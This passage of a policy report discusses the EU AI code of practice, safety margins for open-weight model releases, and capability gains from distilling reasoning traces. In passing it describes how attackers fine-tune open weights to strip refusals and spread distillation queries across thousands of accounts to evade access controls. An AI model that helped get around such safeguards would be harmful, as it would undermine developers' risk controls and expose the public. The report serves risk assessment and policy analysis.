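Companies that sign the code define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, and they must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must cover "capability improvements after the time of assessment", such as those from trace distillation. It must also allow for abilities that tests failed to bring out, such as the one hidden in Qwen2.5, and for people getting around the safeguards.

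The code requires signatories to justify their margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For an open-weight model, one such condition could be the release of an open teacher above a certain score. The company would then have to update its report, although it couldn't withdraw the weights.

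The code is more definite about testing. Signatories must test with as much skill as the people likely to misuse the model, and the code includes fine-tuning among the methods. A competent attacker can fine-tune open weights for a few dollars, so a company that tests only the version it plans to publish would find it hard to show that it had complied.

Several of the code's remedies, such as restricting or recalling a model, can't undo a release of weights. Offering the model through a monitored service before publishing the weights could help. If Alibaba had held back Qwen2.5's weights for five months, it could have first tested the effect of training the model on R1's traces. But the delay would also have held up s1, LIMO and much other research, and a better teacher came out four months after R1 anyway. Waiting gives a developer one more observation of how fast teachers improve, but it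 also delays access for legitimate users.

Companies also have their own safety frameworks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for these frameworks. The template is based on the EU code and includes "appropriate safety margins". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the versions of the companies' frameworks in use in November 2025.

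| Company | Framework | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | May 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | July 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 2025 |

The comparison lists no framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the companies that had said the least publicly about margins, even though they supplied most of the teachers and starting models in the cases.

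All five listed frameworks also predate OpenAI's test of full traces on cyber skills. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, testing an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party "could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. Whether that includes using a teacher released a year later depends on how one reads "feasibly". That teacher isn't available when the open model is released, but the cases show that a developer should expect one.

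### When the teacher is already open

In nine of the ten rows of the first table, the main teacher was an open-weight model. Anyone who can distil R1 can also download and run it. A student that closes only part of the gap with its teacher is still weaker than the teacher, so it gives the public no ability that the teacher's release hadn't already provided. On this view, Qwen2.5-32B needed no extra margin to allow for later training on R1's traces. The important decision was to release R1, and the student only made the same abilities cheaper to run.

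This objection is right about much of the evidence, and open teacher models remain common. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Similarly, the EU code exempts a model from its security rules on theft and unauthorised access if a more capable model is already available for download.

The objection fails when the teacher is closed, as Gemini was for s1, because the controls on the teacher don't apply to a student with published weights. Access rules don't fully prevent this kind of copying. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the three Chinese companies Anthropic accused spread their 16 million exchanges over more than 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A company can also choose prompts that target particular skills (CNAS, 2026). The student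 that OpenAI trained on summaries instead of full traces still did well on cyber tests after a light round of RL.

Losing safeguards also matters mainly when the teacher is closed, because an attacker can remove an open teacher's refusals directly, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

Some students also surpass an open teacher. RL raised Nvidia's 14B student above R1-0528 in programming contests, though not in mathematics or science. A starting model might also know more than its teacher about some subject. If a released model knew virology unusually well but reasoned poorly, training it on traces from an open mathematics model might give it an ability that neither model had. None of the cases tested this in a dangerous field. It is plausible, though, because Li, Liu and colleagues found that the benefits of better facts and of trace training largely added up on science questions.

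A student model's lower running costs can matter too. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes and a 32B student's take up 32, so the student fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 chip while R1 needs nine. A low cost per attempt is valuable when repeated attempts make success more likely. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but one attacking a live system would probably be detected first.

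The objection creates a further problem if every developer uses it. OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with other open models and concluded that the release added little risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single large step, and they recommend judging the absolute risk as well. In the invented example, five releases that each improved on the last by three points would take open models from 45% to the 60% limit, and each developer could truthfully say its model had added very little.
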